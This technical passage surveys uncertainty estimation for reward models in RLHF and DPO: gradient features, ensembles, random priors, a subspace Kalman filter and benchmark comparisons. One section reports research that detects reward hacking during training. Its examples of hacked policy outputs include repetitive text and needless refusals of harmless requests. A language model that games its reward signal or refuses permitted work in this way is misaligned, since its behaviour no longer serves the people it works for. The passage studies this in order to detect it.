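With 1,400 comparisons, the best mix reached 59.7% accuracy on new comparisons, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. Choosing the rival by uncertainty alone did about as well, at 59.6%. With 3,500 comparisons, choosing by strength alone reached 63.5%, while uncertainty alone reached 58.7% and random pairs 54.9%. The larger experiment was run only once, and random pairs did worse in it than with 1,400 comparisons, so results may vary a lot between runs. At most, the results show that a posterior over the last layer can help choose comparisons. The experiments didn't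 test whether the posterior's standard deviations are the right size.

### Responses the last layer can't tell apart

Any last-layer estimate takes the features as given, so it can't detect when the network fails to distinguish two responses. In the earlier small network with all weights at 1, an accurate but hesitant response (a = 1, c = 0) and a confident but wrong one (a = 0, c = 1) both have φ = 1. Then z = 0, so the local norm difference is zero whatever V and β are, and the estimate assigns no uncertainty to the model's prediction that the two responses are equally good.

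More labels for this pair don't help while the network is frozen. If 100 people prefer the accurate response, each answer adds zero to V and to the gradient for θ because z = 0, and the predicted probability stays at 0.5. The maximum-uncertainty rule would never select this pair, even though labeling it would most improve the network if training resumed. Pessimism doesn't help either, since both responses get the same penalty.

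An exact tie is unlikely in a network with 4,096 features, but a near-tie is almost as harmful. If z has length 0.01 and λ = 1, the score is at most 0.01, even if nobody has compared similar responses. The bound then holds only if the true reward gap is just as small, which follows from the assumption that some θ* reproduces the true reward with these features.

Earlier layers may still distinguish the two responses. Zhang and colleagues list using only the last layer as a limitation and suggest that intermediate layers could give more accurate estimates.

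### Using the gradient as the feature vector

Write ∇r(x,y) for the gradient of the score with respect to all trainable weights, and let

z = ∇r(x,y) − ∇r(x,y′).

Each entry of z is the rate at which the reward gap changes with one weight. If only the last layer is trainable, the gradient is φ, so z is the ordinary feature difference.

In the small network, the gradient with respect to (θ, w₁, w₂) is (1, 1, 0) for the accurate response and (1, 0, 1) for the confident one. Their difference is (0, 1, −1). With λ = 1 and no other data, its local norm is √2 ≈ 1.41, and one comparison of the pair lowers it to 0.82. The two responses currently have equal scores, but their gradients differ because changing w₁ or w₂ alone would make the scores unequal.

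Zhu and colleagues make the same substitution when they extend their lemma to nonlinear rewards, but they take the gradient at the unknown true weights.

The difficulty is the size of V. For a model with 8 billion weights, V would take up about 256 exabytes at four bytes per entry, which would fill the memory of more than three billion 80 GB GPUs. Developers often train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. For an adapter with 20 million weights, V would still take up about 1.6 petabytes.

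V itself isn't strictly necessary, though. Let K be the matrix of inner products between all past z's, and let k list the inner products of the new z with each of them. Then

zᵀV⁻¹z = (zᵀz − kᵀ(λI + K)⁻¹k)/λ.

With three past humor comparisons and λ = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, so the score is √(1/4) = 0.50, as before. Apart from a constant factor, the formula is the variance of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Zhang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process on last-layer features, using 2,000 training points.

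For 60,000 comparisons, K takes up only 14 GB. The gradients take up 4.8 terabytes for the adapter, which fits on a few disks, and 1.9 petabytes for all 8 billion weights. So an exact score over an adapter is possible for one fixed set of weights. But the gradients change after an update, and the developer has to recompute them all, with a forward and a backward pass for every response.

### ActiveDPO

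*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient features to choose comparisons for DPO. In DPO, the language model π defines an implicit score, which is τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The gradient of this score therefore comes from the model that the developer is training.

In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The algorithm picks the pair with the largest gradient-based score, adds its zzᵀ to V, and repeats until it has 50 pairs. After labeling, DPO updates the model. The algorithm then recomputes the gradients of all previously selected pairs with the new model to keep V up to date.

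Lin and colleagues shrink the gradients by taking them only with respect to the adapter's weights, then multiplying each one by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers. V then takes up 268 MB. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection approximately preserves inner products. For two vectors of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√8192, or 0.011. In their tests, results got worse with fewer dimensions and did not improve with more.

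The projection limits how long pairs can keep looking entirely new. After 8,192 comparisons in independent directions, V covers the whole projected space, so every later pair looks at least partly familiar, even if its full gradient is unlike any before. At 50 labels a round, this would take at least 164 rounds.

The paper also rescales every gradient to length 1 so that response length doesn't influence the choice. It gives contradictory reasons for this, saying in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. Rescaling removes the bias in either case, and it improved results on long-form question answering but made little difference on summaries. But the theory uses the original gradients, whose lengths indicate how much the score can change, so the bound doesn't apply to the rescaled version.

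### What the gradient bound assumes

The theorem behind ActiveDPO has the form

error in the reward gap ≤ ν · (local norm of the gradient difference) + ε,

where ν is a confidence radius and ε accounts for the network not being linear. It holds for a fully connected network with L layers of width m, if m is large enough. The theory of the neural tangent kernel, which is the matrix of inner products between gradients, shows that in very wide networks this matrix hardly changes during training. The theorem also requires that this matrix be positive definite on the data, that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that training penalize distance from the initial weights.

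The term ε falls only as m^(−1/6), apart from a logarithm, and grows with the number of rounds t as t^(4/3), so keeping it constant while t doubles requires a network 256 times as wide. The term also contains a factor of L^(9/2). With m = 4,096, L = 32 and λ = 1, one part of ε in the second round already exceeds 4 million times an unspecified constant. The true reward gap is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative for a network of this size unless that constant is tiny.

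Language models are transformers, which aren't fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues point to earlier proofs that the kernel stays constant for transformers. But their argument also requires the trained network to converge to the Gaussian process that the kernel defines. Nobody has proved this for transformers in general, and Lin and colleagues call this missing proof the main theoretical gap.

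The theorem assumes that the gradients stay constant during training, but the algorithm recomputes them every round, which would be unnecessary if they did. The more the gradients change, the more useful the recomputation is and the less the theorem applies.

In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two datasets, Lin and colleagues found that ActiveDPO generally led to higher average reward than random selection, the linear method of Das and colleagues, or a heuristic based on predicted reward gaps. With Llama-2-7B on summaries, the methods' average rewards were nearly equal by the last round. The comparison with the linear method is confounded because that method kept choosing among the original responses, while ActiveDPO was given new ones generated by the improving model.

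A separate test gives some evidence for computing features from the model being trained. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of demonstrations and trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One preference dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A selection rule based on fixed features would select the same comparisons for both.

### Detecting reward hacking in a trained latent space

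A similar formula can be useful without estimating uncertainty about the reward. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each prompt and response into a latent vector s of 128 or 256 numbers. A small neural network, the decoder, turns s into a score. Training rewards the model for predicting preferences from s and penalizes it for keeping other information about the text.

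They collect latent vectors for responses from the starting model and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For each response that the policy produces later, they measure the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)).

GPT-4 separately labeled responses as reward hacking if they were very repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution, or strayed from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses had much larger distances than normal ones. Euclidean and cosine distances didn't separate the two groups well.

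To detect hacking, Miao and colleagues flag responses with unusually large D. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so with 128 dimensions, 1% of ordinary responses should have D above about 13.0, which they use as the threshold. The share of flagged responses rose sharply when hacking began, and stopping training then improved the policy. The 1% figure is only nominal, because they discard outlying responses before computing Σ to make the data look more normal, which makes Σ smaller and all distances larger.

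D measures how unusual a response is. Unlike the local norm difference, it doesn't involve the comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't change D if the network stays the same. The comparisons can determine a response's reward well even if the response is unusual.

How developers train the latent space also matters. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, and they conclude that their method works only with InfoRM. This is a warning for last-layer estimates in general, although the evidence is a two-dimensional projection that can distort distances. The finding doesn't contradict the correlation Zhang and colleagues found, which concerned the trend over training rather than identifying individual bad responses.

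Miao and colleagues also subtract γD from the reward during training, where γ is a tuned constant. In comparisons using Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty 39.2% of the time and the policy trained on InfoRM alone 16.3% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%.

The argument that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism assumes a linear reward, though detection doesn't require that assumption. If the reward is θᵀh for a fixed feature vector h, the worst reward within the confidence ellipsoid is the fitted reward minus a multiple of ‖h‖ under the inverse matrix. InfoRM's actual decoder is nonlinear, so the worst case over its weights doesn't have this form.

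The argument would have other gaps even with a linear decoder. Replacing the sum of zzᵀ with a multiple of Σ relies on treating the two responses in a pair as independent draws from the starting model. But they answer the same prompt, so whatever they share cancels in z but still counts in Σ, as in the English example. The argument also moves the minimum over θ inside the average over responses and treats the result as equal, although this turns the average penalty into the more pessimistic per-response one. Finally, InfoRM's penalty doesn't weaken as labels accumulate.

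## Ensembles and other substitutes, and how they compare

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without V or gradient features. A developer fits several reward models with different random choices and uses the standard deviation of their predictions for a reward gap as the uncertainty. This works for any network. For a linear model and the right random choices, the standard deviation converges to the local norm difference as the ensemble grows.

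### When disagreement equals the local norm

Suppose labelers report each reward gap as a number yᵢ, with normal errors of variance 1, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The posterior covariance of the weights is then V⁻¹. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that fitting a model to altered data produces a random draw from this posterior:

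1. Add independent normal noise ξᵢ with variance 1 to each label.
2. Draw a random weight vector θ̃ from the prior.
3. Find the θ that minimizes Σ(yᵢ + ξᵢ − zᵢᵀθ)² + λ‖θ − θ̃‖².

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) contains an earlier version of this result. To verify it, set the gradient to zero, which gives

θ = θ̂ + V⁻¹(Σξᵢzᵢ + λθ̃),

where θ̂ is the ordinary regularized estimate. The term in brackets has covariance Σzᵢzᵢᵀ + λ²·(1/λ)I = V. Multiplying by V⁻¹ changes the covariance to V⁻¹VV⁻¹ = V⁻¹. The predicted gap zᵀθ therefore has variance zᵀV⁻¹z across ensemble members.

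Both kinds of noise matter. If the example with detail and humor had a third feature, formality, and no compared pair differed in it, formality's entry in V would be λ = 1. The standard deviations in a very large ensemble would then be as follows.

| New pair differs in | Both kinds of noise | Label noise only | Random prior only |
|---|---|---|---|
| detail | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| humor | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
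| formality | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the random prior, the ensemble members give identical estimates for formality, even though there are no data on it. Their estimates for detail differ only a tenth as much as they should if label noise is left out.

Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seed can be even worse at measuring uncertainty. The penalized loss of a linear model has a single minimum, so members with different starting weights or a different order of training examples all end at the same θ̂ and give identical scores. Neural networks have many minima, which is why the ten identically configured reward models mentioned earlier gave different scores. But no theorem relates the size of that disagreement to how many relevant comparisons people have made.

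When labels are choices between two responses, the same calculation gives approximately H⁻¹ if the noise on each label has variance σ′(zᵢᵀθ̂). Many developers instead use the bootstrap, which fits each member to comparisons sampled with replacement from the original dataset. The bootstrap shows no uncertainty when the labels are unanimous. If all 99 labelers chose the more detailed response, every resampled dataset contains the same 99 choices, so every member gives detail the same weight, while the Laplace approximation gives that weight a standard deviation of 0.49.

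Osband and colleagues extend the random prior to neural networks by giving each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks, and training adjusts only the first. Where there are data, the trained network compensates for the fixed one. Elsewhere, the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different. They tested this on a game in which only one sequence of up to 60 left or right moves earns a reward, so an agent that moves randomly needs on the order of 2⁶⁰ episodes to find it in the longest version. Only the ensemble with fixed prior networks still worked on the large versions. Pulling each member's weights toward random starting values, as in step 3, helped little in this game, perhaps because a penalty on a network's many weights has only a loose effect on its output.

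### Small ensembles

If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from M members has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35% for 5 members, 16% for 20 and 7% for 100. For the humor pair, with a true score of 0.50, an ensemble of 5 would often give a score between 0.33 and 0.67.

Choosing the pair with the highest estimated uncertainty makes this error worse. If 120 unrelated pairs were all equally uncertain, the largest of the 120 estimates would typically be nearly twice the true value with a 5-member ensemble, and about 1.2 times the true value with 100 members. With a small ensemble, the developer would be choosing largely at random.

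Pessimism has a different problem, which is that M members can disagree in at most M − 1 directions. Suppose two members' weights differ by 0.1 for detail and 0.5 for humor. They agree exactly on the gap between two responses if one has five more units of detail and one less unit of humor than the other. The V score for that pair is still √(25/100 + 1/4) = 0.71. With 5 members and 4,096 features, the ensemble detects no uncertainty along at least 4,092 perpendicular directions.

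This matters little for a pair chosen in advance, because the estimated variance is right on average. But policy training searches for responses with a high score and a low penalty, and some of those will lie where the ensemble members happen to agree. For the same reason, the confidence radius grows like √d when one bound has to cover all pairs.

Ensemble sampling picks a random ensemble member in each round and takes the option that member scores highest. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that about d log n members are enough for regret of order d^(3/2)√n over n rounds when rewards are numbers and linear in the features. This matches Thompson sampling, which draws fresh weights in every round. The paper also proves that with d/2 members or fewer, regret grows in proportion to n on some problems, which means the method never learns to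 choose well on them.

This can happen, for example, when every vector of length at most 1 is an option. Each member first picks the option that points along its own random starting weights. The data then lie in the span of those starting weights, and so does every later estimate and choice. With d/2 members, the span covers half the dimensions, and for a typical θ* the best option in it earns about 71% of the best possible reward, however long the method runs. A reward model is less exposed to this failure because a language model writes the responses, and their features needn't lie in the span of the ensemble's weights.

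For d = 4,096, half of d is 2,048 members, while published ensembles of reward models have between 3 and 100. The theorem of Janz and colleagues shows that 2,000·d·log(n/δ) members are enough, which is about 115 million for 60,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) lowers the order of this number from d log T to d log d + d log log T, where T, like n, is the number of rounds, by redrawing the noise whenever V has grown substantially in some direction. The improvement is small for 60,000 rounds, where the two expressions are about 45,000 and 44,000, leaving out constants. With a million times as many rounds, they would be about 102,000 and 47,000.

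For a linear model with fixed features, an ensemble is a poor substitute for V. Storing 4,096 members takes as much memory as storing V, which gives the exact answer. Ensembles are more useful when the features change during training and rebuilding V would take a lot of computation.

### Regression on pure noise

*Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a regret bound with far fewer ensemble members. Each member is a linear regression fitted to random numbers instead of rewards, with one standard normal number for each past observation. The regression also includes d artificial observations, which contribute the λI term.

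By the calculation above, a member's prediction for an option with features x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. Predictions are close to zero where there are many observations, because the noise averages out, and vary widely where there are few, because a member can fit the noise. The method takes the largest absolute prediction among the M members, multiplies it by a constant, and adds the result to the option's estimated reward as an exploration bonus.

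The maximum is useful because a bonus must rarely be too small. Normal variables are anti-concentrated, meaning they are unlikely to fall very close to zero. A single prediction falls within 0.3 standard deviations of zero 24% of the time, but the chance that 15 independent predictions all do is about 4 in 10 billion. So with 15 members, the probability is above 99.99% that the maximum exceeds 0.3 times the local norm of the best option in every one of 60,000 rounds. The number of members needed grows only like log T and doesn't depend on d.

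The regret bound then follows in a few steps. Write s(x) for the local norm of x, β for the confidence radius and b(x) for the bonus, and suppose the constant is large enough that b(x) ≥ βs(x) for the best option x*. Then

true reward of x* ≤ estimate for x* + βs(x*) ≤ estimate for x* + b(x*).

The method chooses the option x with the highest estimate plus bonus, so the right side is at most the estimate for x plus b(x). That estimate is at most the true reward of x plus βs(x), so the loss in this round is at most βs(x) + b(x). Because a maximum of normal variables is rarely very large, b(x) is at most βs(x) times a factor of order √log A, where A is the number of options, ignoring logarithms of T. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of s(x)² over all rounds, and β is of order √d, so the total regret is of order d√(T log A). If the options were all texts of 100 tokens from Llama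 3's vocabulary, √log A would be about 34.

The guarantee requires redrawing all the noise in every round. Otherwise, earlier noise influences which options the method chose, so the predictions are no longer normally distributed given V. This explains why ensemble sampling, which keeps its noise, needs so many more members. Ash and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that redraws the noise only occasionally, when the set of options is fixed. For the version that needs the least computation, which draws noise once for each new observation, they have a proof only when every option has its own feature.

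The version that needs the least computation is also the one used in practice. It takes about Md multiplications per option, which for 128 members and 4,096 features is 32 times fewer than a calculation with V⁻¹. With 128 members and gradient features from game-playing networks, it did about as well as a leading exploration method on most of eight Atari games, but worse on Montezuma's Revenge, which is known to be hard to explore. The method isn't specific to games, so regressing noise on feature differences would estimate √(zᵀV⁻¹z) for a reward model, again without using any labels.

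### Heads, adapters and epistemic networks

The most direct ensemble consists of separate reward models, such as the three 3-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline. Training and running M models takes M times the computation of one. Sharing one language model takes less computation. Each member then has only its own small network, or head, that turns the last-layer features into a score. This has the same limitation as every last-layer method: each head gives the same score to responses with identical features, so the heads can't disagree about which response is better. Giving each member its own low-rank adapter allows its features to differ too.

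Dropout needs only one model. It randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, and repeated predictions with different values zeroed serve as the ensemble. Osband and colleagues prove that for a fixed dropout rate, the spread of these predictions doesn't change if every training example appears ten times instead of once, so the spread doesn't reflect how many times the same evidence was repeated. The local norm difference would fall by a factor of about √10.

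An epistemic neural network takes an index as an extra input and gives a different plausible reward for each index value. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses one with 100 members on top of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each member adds a trained head to a fixed random one, the prior network of Osband and colleagues. The members all learn from the same labels without added noise. In the linear calculation, a random prior without label noise gives the right uncertainty where there is no data and too little where there is a lot.

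For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across ensemble members. Like the local norm, this variance measures uncertainty about the difference between responses. It also favors pairs where neither response is strongly favored, because the variance of the probability is roughly σ′² times the variance of the reward gap, and σ′ is small when the gap is large. If the gap is 5 for a pair that differs in detail and 0 for a pair that differs in humor, the algorithm selects the humor pair, while the plain H score selects the detail pair.

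In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues computed the disagreement before collecting any labels, so it came entirely from random networks and reflects how far apart the responses' features are.

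| Method | Typical size | Error in the standard deviation | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 5 models | 35% | all weights |
| Adapters | 8 adapters | 27% | the adapter and the head |
| Heads | 20 heads | 16% | the head |
| Dropout | 20 masks | 16% | which values are set to zero |
| Epistemic network | 100 members | 7% | a trained head and a fixed random one |

The errors come from the same normal formula and reflect only the effect of having few members. If the members differ for the wrong reasons, a larger ensemble estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

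### A Kalman filter in a small subspace

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids sampling error by keeping a full covariance matrix, but only for 200 directions in weight space. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on a small set of comparisons, records the weights during training, and finds the 200 directions in which they varied most. After that, the weights are written as θ₀ + Au, where θ₀ and the matrix A stay fixed and u has 200 entries.

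An extended Kalman filter tracks a normal distribution over u. When a new label arrives, the filter approximates the predicted choice probability by a linear function of u, updates the mean and covariance in closed form, and discards the comparison. Let g be the gradient of the reward gap with respect to u. If the assumed noise variance is σ′, the variance of a yes-or-no label, each comparison adds σ′ggᵀ to the inverse covariance, which is the term it would add to H with g in place of z. The filter is therefore close to the one-pass estimator of Li and colleagues, but works on gradient features in 200 dimensions.

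Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and moving through a maze, with 60 comparisons per task. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units. Averaged over tasks, the filter predicted held-out preferences at least as well as an ensemble of 5 networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a sampling method for the last layer. It ran about 5 times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the sampling method, mainly because the other methods refitted to all earlier comparisons after each answer. The filter used 100 draws from its distribution, while the ensemble had only 5 members, but the filter still did best when every method used 5.

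The filter had the lowest average calibration error on the one task where calibration was measured. But policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well regardless of which method learned the rewards, so the better uncertainty estimates made no visible difference to the final behavior. The main experiments used simulated labels, and when the labels came from several people, none of the methods predicted preferences well.

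The filter detects no uncertainty outside its 200 directions. An ensemble of 201 members has the same limit, and also has sampling error within those directions. Zhou and Biyik say it's unclear whether the method would work for very large reward models. For 8 billion weights, A alone would take 6.4 terabytes. For an adapter with 20 million weights, A would take 16 GB, which is practical, though 200 directions would be a tiny share of the 20 million.

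### The DeepMind result

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving in labels so far. Their algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary offline training on 200,000 labels. They measured performance on 1,000 new prompts by how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also supplied the training labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. Every label therefore comes from the same fixed reward, which satisfies an assumption that human labelers may violate. The experiment also can't show whether the trained model exploits errors in the judge.

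The algorithm differs from the offline baseline in several ways besides uncertainty:

- **Fresh responses.** The offline baseline collects all its comparisons between responses from the starting model. The new algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so people would compare responses from the current policy.
- **An affirmative nudge.** Training raises or lowers a response's probability according to how likely it is to beat the other response in its pair. The algorithm adds a small positive constant to this signal. Without it, performance eventually collapsed in online training.
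- **Choice of pairs for training the policy.** For each label, the new algorithm updates the policy on eight ordered pairs, six of which combine responses with very high and very low estimated rewards. The baseline uses two, both from a random pair.

An intermediate version shares all of these features but asks about two random responses out of 16. Without any estimate of uncertainty, it did much better than offline training, and asking about the most uncertain pair improved on it further. This further improvement is the evidence that uncertainty helps, since the tenfold figure combines all the changes. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the uncertainty version also uses a larger head for its main reward estimate, though Asghari and colleagues found that such a head didn't help their other algorithms.

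They also project that a million labels would match a billion under offline training, a thousandfold reduction. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold result.

### Exploring without an estimate

The success of the intermediate version suggests that much of the benefit of exploration comes from comparing responses close to what the policy currently writes. For example, if training has made responses more detailed, labels on new samples test whether the reward model should score detail highly.

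Developers can make such comparisons more varied without measuring uncertainty. They can pair responses from two checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at different points in training. The average feature difference then points in the direction training has moved the policy, and the policy is most likely to exploit errors in that direction. Developers can also draw n samples and compare the one with the highest estimated reward to the lowest or to a random one, as the later version of the one-pass method does.

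Pairing checkpoints, like the best-against-worst rule, has no mechanism for stopping, because two checkpoints may keep differing in how much detail their responses give long after labelers have settled how much people like detail.

### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods directly:

- a Bayesian linear head, which applies the local norm to the last-layer features of a frozen language model;
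- an ensemble of 20 small heads on the same kind of frozen features;
- an ensemble of 8 adapters;
- dropout with 20 masks, in a model trained by DPO.

The researchers trained each method on the preference datasets UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which other developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout take more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. All methods then predicted preferences on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

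The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions (those with non-overlapping intervals) and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = C₊/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C₋/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the accuracy, and C₊ and C₋ are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct, or confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and is confident in 60% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. Then C₊ = 0.48, C₋ = 0.04 and the score is 0.57 − 0.11 = 0.46.

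This score depends heavily on accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and no uncertainty estimate, so that every prediction counts as confident, would score 0.62. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good uncertainty estimate unless the competing methods are about equally accurate. But the researchers required reasonable calibration when choosing each method's settings, which should exclude the most extreme cases.

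The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, and the researchers don't recommend a single method. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones, where they fell behind adapters and dropout. This fits the theory, since the local norm treats the features as fixed and adapters can change them. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

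Starting from a tuned model also makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. The matrix V includes the 62,000 comparisons used to fit the head but none of the 26 million that shaped the features. The score therefore measures uncertainty about the last layer only, even though the comparisons that made the features useful contain far more information.

All four methods were similarly well calibrated in the detailed comparison, which used general-purpose models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01. Smaller models gave more predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the rest. Across all settings, observed frequencies usually fell outside the bounds by less than 0.04, but this error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads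 on the 32-billion-parameter model.

These results tell us less about the local norm difference than the name "Bayesian linear head" suggests, because the study adds the uncertainties of the two responses instead of measuring the uncertainty of the difference between them. Adding them can overstate the uncertainty of the gap, but two other choices lower the estimate. The study uses V, whose scores are too small to serve as standard deviations, and multiplies them by β = 0.5, compared with 2 for the heads and for dropout.

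The treatment of λ adds to the overstatement. In the printed formulas, the fit averages the loss over comparisons while V sums over them, so on UltraFeedback the same λ is about 62,000 times stronger in the fit than in V. A λ chosen for the fit is therefore very small in V, which inflates the uncertainty from features that two responses share.

Replacing the two intervals with one for z would be easy, since the features and the matrix are already available. It could alter the ranking, because only the Bayesian head's uncertainty grows with everything two responses share. The ensembles would change too, because differences between their members' zero points would cancel. The study limits those differences with a training penalty that keeps scores near zero.
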